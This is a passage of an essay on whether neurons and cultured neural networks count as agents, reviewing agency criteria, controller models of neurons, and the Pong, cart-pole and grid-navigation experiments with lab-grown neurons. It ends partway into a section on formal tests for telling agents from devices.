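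An asterisk in the table marks a judgment that goes beyond what Potter and Mitchell wrote. They did not score a thermostat or a culture.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | Neuron | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | low* | high | high* | partial: each cell has a membrane, the layer has none* |
| Persistence | passive* | high | high, if fed* | months, if fed* |
| Endogenous activity | low* | high | high in pacemakers* | high* |
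| Holistic integration | low* | high | high* | partial* |
| Low-level indeterminacy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiple realisability | yes* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| Historicity | its designer's* | high | high, through the animal's ancestry* | inherited by the cells, short for the network* |
| Agent-level normativity | none* | high | belongs to the animal; unclear in a dish* | unclear* |

Two of the criteria in the table do little to distinguish agents from other systems. Indeterminacy applies to every physical system, and even a thermostat responds to a large-scale quantity, since countless arrangements of molecules can produce the same temperature. Potter and Mitchell would reply that they need these criteria to show that agents can exist, not to identify them.

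The neuron scores about as well as the bacterium until the last row, where Potter and Mitchell appeal to evolution. When multicellular bodies evolved from single cells, most body cells lost the chance to reproduce directly, and natural selection began to favour whatever helped the whole body. A neuron's machinery evolved because of what it did for animals. In their words, "Individual neurons do not feel rewards or punishments; the agent does". Cell death gives this argument some support. Many developing neurons destroy themselves if they don't receive growth factors from the cells they connect to. This helps match the number of neurons to the body's needs, but it is hard to describe as a cell pursuing its own survival.

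The argument is weaker for a neuron in a dish. Selection explains how the cell came to have its machinery, but there is no longer an animal that its firing could help or harm. On Potter and Mitchell's account, either the norms for its firing no longer apply without the animal, or the cell acquires norms of its own, perhaps by maintaining itself.

### Three theories of the neuron as a small agent

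Other theorists attribute goals to neurons even inside the animal. In an early version of this view, A. Harry Klopf, who worked for the US Air Force, proposed in *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982) that each neuron acts to obtain excitation, which it treats as pleasure, and to avoid inhibition, which it treats as pain.

The mechanism works through the junctions between cells. When a neuron fires, the junctions that were active just beforehand become open to change for a short time. If more excitation follows the spike, the excitatory junctions among them strengthen, and the neuron fires more readily the next time it receives similar input. If inhibition follows, the inhibitory junctions strengthen, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire. The change thus depends on the consequences of the cell's own output, much as an animal's training depends on what follows its behaviour. This rule predicts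 that excitation that follows a neuron's spikes will change its later firing more than the same amount delivered regardless of when it fires.

This rule doesn't require pleasure or pain, and we could build it into a circuit. The goal Klopf proposed is also an odd one for a cell, because too much excitation can kill a neuron.

In *Nano-intentionality* (2008), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch argued that cells with a nucleus have a tiny, intrinsic precursor of intentionality, the philosophers' term for the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. His reason was that these cells can rearrange their own molecules in response to new circumstances. A neuron grows branches, moves receptors and alters its connections, whereas a transistor keeps the structure it was made with. Fitch thought that a mind requires nano-intentionality combined with a great deal of information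 processing, and he did not claim that a cell has thoughts.

His proposal predicts less than Klopf's. It implies that individual neurons reorganise themselves in ways that matter to cognition, and that a network of fixed parts would lack intrinsic intentionality however well it performed. We can test the first claim, but it is hard to see what observation would count against the second.

Moore, Genkin and colleagues, in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (2024), give the idea a mathematical form. They suggest that a neuron's output affects its later input, through loops of other neurons or through the outside world, and that the neuron works to steer this environment towards a desired state. In their simplest case,

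x(t + 1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

u(t) = w x(t)

where x is the state of the environment as the neuron receives it, u is the neuron's output and w is the strength of a junction. If the aim is to bring x to zero in one step, the best value of w is −a/b. The difficulty is that the neuron has no way of knowing a or b in advance.

In Moore and colleagues' solution, the neuron goes directly from past experience to its next output. Suppose that on one occasion x was 1, the neuron did nothing, and x became 1.2. On another occasion x was 0, the neuron's output was 1, and x became 0.5. Now x is 1 again. In a linear system we can add the first episode to −2.4 times the second, which gives a starting state of 1, an output of −2.4 and a result of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The right output is therefore −2.4, which we found without working out a or b.

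A neuron would not have to store these episodes. It could keep running totals of how its output goes together with its input, and in simplified form the junction strength would follow

w ∝ Σ u(k) x(k) − c Σ u(k) x(k + 1)

The first total pairs each output with the input just before it and strengthens the junction. The second pairs the output with the input that follows and weakens the junction, and c is generally less than 1. This resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists had already observed. In that pattern, a junction tends to strengthen if its signal arrives just before the receiving cell fires and to weaken, by a smaller amount, if the signal arrives just after. The weakening had seemed puzzling because a signal that arrives after a spike can't have caused the spike. In the controller model, the later signal carries information about whether the spike had the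 desired effect.

The model also suggests a use for spontaneous activity. If the output is always the same multiple of the input, past experience doesn't reveal what the output does by itself. Moore and colleagues simulated such a controller and changed a and b after 25 steps. Nothing seemed wrong until they disturbed the environment at step 55, when the controller failed to correct the error and often made it grow. With a little random noise in the output (a variance of one millionth), the controller learned the new values and recovered. Some of a neuron's apparently pointless firing might likewise test its environment.

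Moore and colleagues cite further evidence:

- A neuron fires at almost the same moments each time it receives the same fluctuating current, but irregularly under a constant current. The model explains this because a constant input provides too little variety to compute a response from.
- In data from flies, salamanders, mice and rats, the influence of a neuron's own recent spikes on its next ones changes with the statistics of its input.
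- Rodents can learn to report the electrical stimulation of a single neuron, and stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex can move the whiskers, so one cell's output can travel far enough to matter.

They also propose a new test, injecting currents that vary less and less to see whether spike timing deteriorates as the mathematics implies.

They call each of these explanations circumstantial evidence and argue that together they are strong. That seems too generous, because they reconstructed the neurons' responses from recordings of cells cut off from their normal loops. Such data can show that a neuron's behaviour is compatible with control, but these cells could not affect their input and so were not controlling it. The existing data also don't exclude the traditional explanation for irregular firing under constant current, which is random noise in the ion channels. The model also treats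 the environment as linear and leaves open how a group of such neurons would interact. *Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* addresses another gap, how a cell would decide on each spike.

Even if the model is correct and neurons are controllers, they need not be agents, since a thermostat is also a controller. Moore and colleagues assume a target state for the neuron and acknowledge that the choice of objective is flexible, so their theory explains how a neuron could pursue a goal but not why that goal belongs to the neuron.

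### Whether cell agency can be tested

Some critics think that all such claims add nothing to biology. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that mechanisms and natural selection don't explain. They argue that a system's behaviour alone never shows which goal it has. If a stem cell dies without developing into a specialised cell, for example, its behaviour doesn't show whether it missed its goal or whether death was the goal. Defining a goal as the state a system reliably reaches doesn't help, because all animals reliably die, so death would count as their goal.

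DiFrisco and Gawne similarly object to crediting actions to the whole organism. They argue that biologists establish causes by changing one thing and observing another. We can alter a protein or a membrane, but we can't alter the whole cell while leaving its parts alone, so no experiment can show that the whole cell rather than its parts was responsible. This directly challenges the holistic integration proposed by Potter and Mitchell, who can answer that an experiment can still show how much the effect of one part depends on the others. DiFrisco and Gawne accept such interactions but consider them ordinary mechanisms.

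DiFrisco and Gawne also object to talk of choice. The switch *E. coli* can make from digesting glucose to digesting lactose could be called a decision, but a heated fluid can also switch between patterns of flow, and they see no principled way to grant agency to the bacterium and withhold it from the fluid. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that nothing goes well or badly for the fluid. The distinction then depends entirely on normativity, the condition that is hardest to test experimentally.

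How far the criticism applies to neurons depends on the sense of "agent". Samir Okasha distinguishes four:

| Sense of "agent" | What it requires | Does a neuron qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | behaviour with an internal cause | yes, when it fires spontaneously |
| Intelligent | sensing the environment and responding flexibly | yes, but so does a thermostat |
| Rational | choices consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a single aim | unknown: someone would first have to say what counts as its choices |
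| Intentional | action caused by beliefs, desires and intentions | no evidence |

Okasha also separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the advice to treat them as agents to better understand their evolved behaviour. Someone could accept the advice and reject the claim. He adds that none of the four senses captures the autonomy that seems to set organisms apart from their own cells and organs. A beating heart, for example, is an agent in the minimal sense.

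The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He thinks agency is something for mechanisms to explain, not a rival explanation. Melting is real although it consists of molecules breaking their bonds, and in his view agency is real in the same way. Natural selection may have given foxes the tendency to chase hares, but we can't tell from that when a particular fox will give up. He points out that biologists already speak of error correction when cells copy DNA, and an error requires a standard that the process is meant to meet.

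This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mechanism disproves agency, but one of Ball's examples shows why the critics' caution is still necessary. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, cannot propel themselves. They drift by diffusion until they collide with a host. Yet Ball compares a phage pursuing a bacterium to a fox pursuing a hare, and attributes the phage's pursuit to feedback between sensing and movement.

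Supporters of agency have also limited their claims. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, keeps the eight criteria but concludes that the evidence doesn't support literal claims that organisms purposively control their own development. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend goal-based explanations on practical grounds, because they can be shorter than a step-by-step account and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

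The theory that neurons are controllers can be tested, whereas the claim that neurons are agents is too vague to test as it stands. An experimenter could connect a neuron to a computer that injects less current when the cell spikes, then reverse the rule so that spikes increase the current. A second neuron would receive a recording of the same current, which its own spikes could not change. If neurons are controllers, the first cell should adjust its firing to bring its input back to the earlier level, and the second should not. If both cells changed in the same way, or neither changed, that would count against the theory. A positive result would also show which level of input the cell restores, a value that Moore and colleagues have so far had to assume.

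## Experiments in which cultured neurons control a game or a robot

The activity of neurons in a dish has very few consequences for the cells to adapt to, so experimenters create some by connecting the cells to a game, a simulated animal or a robot. The Doom system did this, but its software was learning at the same time as the cells, and the organoids in the Braille study received no feedback. Other groups have fixed the rules that link the tissue to the task, which makes it easier to tell whether the tissue itself has improved.

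### The Potter laboratory's simulated animals

Steve Potter's laboratory, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Emory University, developed the basic form of this experiment, which Yaron and colleagues trace to the "animat in a Petri dish". A culture's firing moved a simulated animal, or animat, and electrical stimulation gave the cells information about the animat's surroundings.

*Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (Chao, Bakkum and Potter, 2008) describes early experiments in which cultures drove an animat or a mobile robot without a defined goal. Other animats avoided obstacles or followed objects, but their responses were fixed and they did not learn. Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues connected the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot and altered the sensors on one side. The brainstem tended to compensate for the imbalance, and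 the robot's behaviour changed unpredictably over the long term.

Chao and colleagues wanted to direct such changes. There were too many ways of linking cells to a task to try them all on living tissue, so in their 2008 study they used a simulated network of 1,000 model neurons with 50,000 connections and 60 virtual electrodes. The animat moved inside a circle with a radius of 50 units, and its goal was to reach a small circle at the centre and stay there. Every five seconds the program sent the network three pulses, which depended on the quarter of the circle the animat was in. It then used the firing in the next tenth of a second to calculate a movement:

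CA = Σ F(k) × (x(k) − c) / Σ F(k)

F(k) is the firing rate at electrode k, x(k) is the electrode's position, and c is the centre of the electrode grid. CA, the centre of activity, therefore points towards the side of the network that fired more. At the start of each experiment, the researchers rescaled CA so that the untrained network's average response moved the animat one unit towards the goal. The network then had to maintain this behaviour, or restore it after the researchers changed the sensory signals.

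When the animat moved inwards, the network received random background pulses, which help keep its connections stable. When it moved outwards, a training program picked one of 660 patterns of paired pulses (60 electrodes times 11 delays) and repeated it for five seconds. If the next movement was better, the program added a copy of that pattern to the pool, raising its chance of selection from 1 in 660 to 2 in 661. If it was worse, the program removed a copy, unless only one was left.

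The animat could relearn its task this way, but only with suitable sensory signals and varied training patterns that the program chose according to performance. Different sets of connection strengths could produce the same behaviour.

The training program was responsible for much of the improvement. Nobody could predict how a given stimulation pattern would change the network, so the program tried different patterns and increasingly used those that happened to help. This method requires a network that can change, but the network doesn't need to be alive.

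Bakkum, Chao and Potter used a living cortical network in another goal-directed task that year. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues call the results promising but say few significant advances followed. Yaron and colleagues mention one later attempt, a 2012 study in which dividing hippocampal neurons into separate compartments improved goal-directed behaviour.

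Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) argue in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that the first attempts at goal-directed behaviour were not robust or detailed enough to show that a culture had learned. Brett Kagan, the lead author, works for Cortical Labs, which had by then presented its own Pong experiment as the first success.

### Pong on a chip

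The company called its Pong system DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used cortical cells from mouse embryos, about 800,000 to a chip, which were ready after about ten days. They also used human cortical neurons grown from stem cells, about a million to a chip, which took about eighty. The chip had some 26,000 electrodes on eight square millimetres and could record from 1,024 of them at a time. Eight electrodes delivered all the signals to the cells:

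| Event in the game | Signal to the cells |
|---|---|
| Ball in play | 75-millivolt pulses at an electrode that depends on the ball's position relative to the paddle, from 4 a second when the ball is at the far wall to 40 a second when it reaches the paddle's side |
| Hit | 75-millivolt pulses at all eight electrodes together, 100 a second for a tenth of a second |
| Miss | 150-millivolt pulses at random electrodes and times, about 5 a second for four seconds, then four seconds without stimulation |

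After a miss, the ball started again in a random direction. Every 10 milliseconds the software compared the firing in two sets of motor regions, separate from the stimulating electrodes, and moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active. Most cultures are more active in some areas than in others, which would drive the paddle to one side. The software therefore rescaled the activity of both sets towards a common rate of 20 spikes a second, but it had no trained weights.

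In a pilot study, a program tried several layouts of the motor regions and favoured those that returned the ball more often. The team then used its most frequent choice for every culture. The pilot also revealed a problem with the recordings. Electrodes near a stimulating pulse can record it as a spike, so a chip without any cells may appear to play. The team's first filter missed some of these false spikes, so for the main experiment they switched to one that ignored all motor readings whenever the system sent a pulse.

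The main experiment had 399 twenty-minute sessions. Kagan and colleagues compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes with that in the remaining fifteen.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies lengthen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | firing, with ball signals and feedback | 101, from 9 cultures | yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons | firing, with ball signals and feedback | 138, from 11 cultures | yes (t = 10.44) |
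| Resting cultures | firing, with no signals sent | 42, from 20 cultures | no |
| Chips without cells | electrical noise in the medium | 80, from 6 chips | no |
| Simulation | random numbers | 38, from 3 random seeds | no |

A t value is the average change divided by its uncertainty. If each test compared the two periods of the same session, dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells. These gains are clear, but the cells were far from mastering the game, since the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long.

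The t values also make the result look more certain than it is. The 138 sessions with human cells came from 11 cultures, so a single culture that happened to drift in a helpful direction could supply a dozen good sessions. The human cells improved partly because they started badly, doing worse in the first five minutes than the chips without cells. By the end, both the mouse and the human neurons had longer average rallies than every control group. But the mouse cultures missed the serve about as often as the chips without cells, and the human cultures had no more long rallies than those chips or the resting cultures.

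Kagan and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the improvement. Kidney cells, which are alive but don't fire, showed no improvement. The paddle driven by random numbers moved the most but did no better than the other controls, so more movement alone didn't help either.

### Whether the feedback mattered

In a further 486 sessions, the team varied what followed a miss. One group of cultures received the usual feedback. A "silent" group instead received no stimulation for the same length of time before the ball restarted in a random direction. This group also received no special signal for a hit. For the "no-feedback" group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so the cells still received the ball's position but no signal of success or failure.

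Only the group with the usual feedback improved significantly over a session. The silent group did worse than that group but better than the no-feedback group. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for improvement. Kagan and colleagues explain this with the free energy principle, according to which neurons act to make their input more predictable. They also mention a simpler mechanism, in which the regular pulses after a hit might stabilise the connections active at the time, while the random pulses after a miss might disrupt them. Firing patterns that returned the ball would then last longer than those that missed it.

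Either mechanism would count as adaptation to consequences, but a third possible explanation would not. The three groups differed in the amount and kind of stimulation they received, as well as in whether it depended on play. Four seconds of strong random pulses may make a culture more excitable, or make its activity more even, and so improve its play at Pong regardless of when the pulses arrive. To rule this out, an experimenter would record the feedback that one culture receives during play and deliver it to a second culture whose own hits and misses do not affect the stimulation. Kagan and colleagues did not run this control. They acknowledge that the statistics of stimulation differed between conditions and propose future tests with stimulation unrelated to the game.

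Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-rich polymer with no cells, also improved at Pong. They take it as a reason for careful controls. A better score shows that something in the loop retained a trace of earlier events, which materials other than living neurons can also do.

The DishBrain team did not randomise the experiments or hide the conditions from the people running them, though it hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis. The team found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh in each session.

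### Balancing a pole with organoids

University of California laboratories ran the cart-pole experiments, with no authors from Cortical Labs. Robbins and colleagues used organoids grown from mouse embryonic stem cells. The task, which engineers have long used to test controllers, is to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, much like balancing a ruler on an open palm. Occasional correct pushes aren't enough, because the pole can fall during a brief lapse.

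To map each organoid's wiring, the researchers recorded its spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons. They then stimulated each neuron 50 times and noted which others responded within 18 milliseconds and how much activity followed within 200 milliseconds. They used this map to choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, coded as a rate of pulses, and two whose firing would set the force on the cart, between −10 and 10 newtons. They preferred pairs with a strong direct connection. If the pole never stayed up for more than ten seconds in the first training period, they chose different neurons.

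Another 5 to 12 neurons served only for training. An episode ended when the pole tilted past 16 degrees. The software then compared the average balancing time over the last 5 episodes with the average over the last 20, and if the recent average was lower, it could deliver a training signal. While the pole was up, there was none. The experimenters compared three ways of choosing the signal:

- no signal at all
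- pulses to five training neurons in random order
- pulses to a pair of training neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning program, which favoured pairs that had preceded improvements

Training ran in cycles of about 15 minutes with 45 minutes of rest in between, and each experiment alternated between at least two of these methods. The data cover 16 organoids and 38 experiments. A cycle counted as proficient if the 90th percentile of balancing time across its episodes beat a threshold based on the top 1% of results from the best random controller.

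| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 (2.3%) |
| Random | 68 | 3 (4.4%) |
| Adaptive | 92 | 21 (22.8%) |

In one long experiment, described in a December 2024 preprint, adaptive training repeatedly raised the balancing time from about 10 seconds to over 60. For the version published in *Cell Reports* in February 2026, UC Santa Cruz (2026) gives success rates of 4.5% with random training and 46% with consistent adaptive training. The 46% rate probably comes from extended experiments in which every cycle used adaptive training. If so, those experiments had no untrained or random cycles for comparison.

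The training program searches for stimulation that improves behaviour, as did the one Potter's laboratory had used on simulated neurons. Unlike the trained software in the Doom system, it can affect the cart only through the organoid. It never changes how the angle becomes pulses or how spikes become force, and it delivers no training stimulation while the pole is up. If the organoid balances the pole for longer after training, something in the tissue must have changed.

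It is less certain that adaptive choice made the difference, because the adaptive signal used two neurons and the random signal used five. Pairs might work better than groups of five even when chosen at random. A comparison with random pairs would have tested this. The cycles also came from a small number of organoids, so, like the Pong sessions, they were not independent.

Performance could stay above the threshold for hours while adaptive training continued, but Robbins says in Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* that the organoids did not retain the skill for long. This leaves open whether training rewired the tissue or only temporarily put it in a state that helped performance.

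### Twelve settings out of 1,296

Zhou and colleagues tested which kinds of stimulation allow a culture to learn at all, using 26 cultures of human neurons and over 4,000 hours of play. All of the researchers work at Cortical Labs or the Honda Research Institute Europe, and they ran the experiments on CL1 units, which Cortical Labs sells.

The task was to find food on a six-by-six grid. A sensor detected whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder turned each of these three readings into a different rate of stimulation. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, "left" gave 4, "ahead" gave 22 and "right or behind" gave 40. In the later experiments, all the pulses went to one central region of the chip. Three outer regions stood for turning left, moving forward and turning right, and the region whose firing rose most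 above its usual level determined the move. The layout did not link any rate to a particular outer region, so the culture had to supply that link.

Reaching the food or moving to where it smelled stronger triggered regular bursts of pulses, while bumping into a wall or moving to where it smelled no stronger triggered random ones.

The team varied six properties of the stimulation, such as its strength and maximum rate, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tried each in runs of 30 moves on 16 cultures. They then selected 64 combinations and tested each one four times on ten other cultures, either in one run of 150 moves or in five episodes of 30 moves separated by two minutes' rest. Twelve combinations consistently did better than simulated random spikes and replayed spontaneous activity.

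For the five-episode version, they also measured how often the culture's move was right for the sensor reading. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Group | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Chips without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Best recordings with the moves reassigned | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

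Most of the improvement came in the last episode, and most of it consisted in moving forward at the right moments.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the cells, because the encoder and decoder stayed fixed throughout each trial. But the best of many settings can score well by luck. If none of the 64 settings had any effect, and each score averaged four episodes of 30 independent guesses, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the luckiest setting would typically be right about 43% of the time. The observed 53% is higher, but real cultures differ from one another and tend to repeat the same responses, which makes extreme scores more common than in this example.

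Zhou and colleagues interpret the worst group's steady decline as adaptation that happened not to suit the task, but random drift could also explain it. If the cultures drifted at random while they played, their scores would spread out over time, and anyone who then picked out the highest and lowest scorers would find one group rising and the other falling.

The controls don't rule out a lucky match between firing and moves. The reassigned recordings came from the most successful runs, and reassigning the moves would remove a lucky match as well as a learned one. The chips without cells show that the software can't do the task alone, but they scored only 7 to 10%, far below guessing, so they don't show how a living culture would perform without learning. No control used a living culture whose feedback was unrelated to its moves.

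The best remedy is to test the chosen settings again on fresh data. Zhou and colleagues did test the 64 shortlisted settings on new cultures, although the electrode layout had changed by then. The worst group in the table came from that shortlist, so success in the first round did not guarantee success in the second. They then chose the 12 finalists using the second round's own results. They state that they applied the best settings to different cultures in different sessions and saw learning again, but they give no separate figures, so the 12 settings are good candidates that have yet to be confirmed.

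### Neurons against a learning program

The same study compared the cultures with about 9,500 configurations of deep Q-networks (DQNs), standard programs that learn by trial and error to estimate the value of each possible move. Zhou and colleagues gave the DQNs the same 150 moves as the cultures. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best DQNs in a single run and 1.25 times as much over five episodes. The DQNs needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' final performance. Yaron and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Khajehnejad and colleagues, in which neurons also learned faster than such programs when training data were scarce.

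Comparing the cultures and DQNs over an equal number of moves favours the cultures, because DQNs are designed for long training on complicated tasks and 150 moves is very little for them. The task here is to match each of three readings to one of three moves. That allows only 27 fixed rules, which a much simpler program could search quickly. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out such programs because they wanted to compare learning in two kinds of network.

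The cultures were also much slower. With the best settings, a move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 moves lasted 15 to 30 minutes, not counting rests. A computer can run four times as many moves in seconds. If the results from the 12 settings hold up, they are evidence that living tissue may need fewer examples than a DQN on a very simple task.

### The argument over "sentience"

Critics objected less to DishBrain's scores than to the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* in *Neuron*, which had also published the experiment. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and its 28 other authors commented on it and signed it. They contrasted the enthusiastic media coverage with what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists. They argued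 that the terms "intelligence" and "sentience" lacked support, that the DishBrain team had oversold its results and overlooked earlier research, and that such misunderstandings could distort ethical debate.

The ten original authors replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. Two of them, Kagan and Andy Kitchen, worked for Cortical Labs, and the others were at universities and research institutes. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In the literature on the free energy principle, ordinary words have technical meanings. "Surprise", for instance, measures how improbable an event is and implies no feeling. They added that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their own usage fits many of them. They denied seeking controversy, conceded that their introduction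 had left out relevant earlier studies, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

Even when a paper defines a word technically, the word may suggest something else to people who read it in the title. The original paper's definition is very broad, since it requires only that a system respond adaptively to sensory impressions. The hydrogel that improved at Pong might meet it, though few people would conclude that a gel can feel. The reply cites an analysis in which under 9% of reactions to the experiment were negative, which is some evidence that the experiment was popular but not that the word was apt.

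"Playing Pong" raises a milder version of the same problem. The NESS (2022), a neurologist's blog, calls the game a metaphor because the same signals could have been displayed in hundreds of other ways. As Scientific American explained when the paper came out, the cells responded to electrical pulses, and the researchers converted the pulses and responses into a picture of the game. This doesn't count against learning. A rat pressing a lever for food doesn't know what the experiment is about either, and we can still ask whether the food changes its behaviour. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the results more modestly as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

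### How far the cultures adapted

If adaptation only requires that inputs influence outputs, then all of these cultures adapted, and so did the organoids used to read Braille. To adapt to consequences, the tissue must also change because of the effects of its own activity, and that change must improve what it does next.

The Pong and cart-pole experiments make this likely. In both, scores rose although no software learned to read the tissue's signals or make the moves for it, and they rose less when the researchers withheld the feedback or chose it at random. The two groups used different tissue and different tasks, and only one has a commercial interest in the outcome. But neither group gave one culture the feedback that another had received, which would be the most direct test of whether the link between a culture's actions and its feedback matters. The grid experiment is weaker evidence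 until its best settings succeed again on new cultures, with published figures.

The neurons may still have learned even though people and programs decided which changes to encourage, just as a dog learns the behaviour its trainer chooses to reward. But a trained dog can perform its trick the next day, whereas the Pong cultures apparently had to begin again in each session, and the organoids soon lost their skill. Kagan and colleagues point out that cortical cells aren't specialised for long-term memory, so other kinds of neurons might do better. For now, the experiments support adaptation that lasts for minutes, or for hours if training continues, but not a skill that a culture keeps.

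## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

A culture of neurons that improves at Pong may be an agent, or it may be a device whose settings have shifted helpfully. Computer scientists face the same uncertainty about software, and some have proposed formal tests to resolve it. One test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had other effects. Another looks at how its response to input changes over time, and another at whether a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. The tests give different results for some simple cases, including the thermostat.

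### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

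Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

p q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

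If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If an experimenter reverses the cheese probability, so that q = 0.1, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left with probability 0.70. The same happens if the experimenter instead leaves the cheese mostly on the right but makes the floor so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch sides after either change alone but not after both, whereas a mouse with a fixed habit of going right would never switch.

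The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new probabilities in place for many trials and measures the mouse's choices once they have settled. Moving the cheese once without warning would show nothing, because even a perfectly rational mouse couldn't adapt.

Two further checks help to identify what the mouse is doing. In one, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice, so the location of the cheese should stop influencing what it chooses. If the mouse still turns towards the cheese, it may only be following a smell. In the other, the mouse is equally likely to get cheese in either square. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

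A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think this shows that simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. They treat a program that has finished learning the same way, and regard its training process as the agent.

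A single bacterium may also fail the causal test. *E. coli*'s rule for when to tumble would not reverse if rising sugar began to lead to poison. A population of bacteria might evolve a different rule, but an individual cell would probably keep swimming towards the poison. If so, the causal test is stricter than Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of minimal agency. The test requires a system to revise its policy when the consequences change, whereas their definition requires only that the system regulate its interactions according to its own norms.

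### Reversing the paddle

The matching test for a neural culture reverses the effect of its firing. Once a culture has improved at Pong, an experimenter could swap the motor regions for "up" and "down" and leave the ball signals and feedback unchanged. An agent trying to hit the ball should learn to use the regions the other way round.

Suppose a culture moves the paddle the right way 60% of the time before the swap. If its firing doesn't change, it will be right only 40% of the time afterwards. If it then only forgets its old habits, its firing will become unrelated to the ball and its score will rise to 50%. The culture would therefore pass only if its score rose clearly above 50%. The result would be more convincing if the culture did the same after the experimenter restored the original rule.

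The Pong cultures seemed to start afresh in each session, so the swap would have to happen during a session and leave enough time for new learning. The test would also need two groups of control cultures. One would keep the original paddle rule throughout, to show how much performance drifts without a swap. The other would receive stimulation recorded from a playing culture, to show whether any change depended on the effects of the cells' own firing.

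The Pong experiment did not include this test. The researchers varied what happened after a miss but kept the same rule for moving the paddle. In the grid experiment, the researchers reassigned the moves only in existing recordings, so the cells could not respond to the change. The cart-pole team chose new input and output neurons for some organoids, but did so to find an arrangement that worked rather than to see whether the tissue would adjust. The closest results came from the Potter laboratory's simulated network and the lamprey brainstem, but there the researchers changed the sensory signals rather than the effects of the firing.

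As with the thermostat, the test result depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. If someone reversed the forces on the cart, the program that trains the organoid would search for stimulation that worked under the new rule. The organoid and the program might pass together even if the organoid could not pass alone. The same is true of the Doom system, whose encoder and decoder can both relearn.

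A failure on the test would be hard to interpret. A mouse that doesn't like cheese would fail the cheese test and still be an agent. Likewise, a culture might fail to adjust to the reversed paddle either because it cannot change its policy or because nothing in the game matters to it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds in the best possible way to every change, which no one expects of a layer of neurons. The procedure can also mistake several agents with a shared goal for one. In their example, it assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot assistant who want the same outcome to a single agent. It therefore might not distinguish a culture that is one agent from a culture whose neurons are separate agents with a common aim.

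Passing this test would not show whether a system has experiences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the test, and the term concerns only what a system does.

### Three classes of information processing

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and a group of ethicists and physicists think behaviour is a poor guide to agency because circumstances can hide what a system is capable of, as when the best poker player at a table loses to better cards. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025), they therefore look at how a system transforms its input. They write I for the input, R for the response and ε for random error, and they distinguish three classes.

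**Class I** systems react without memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

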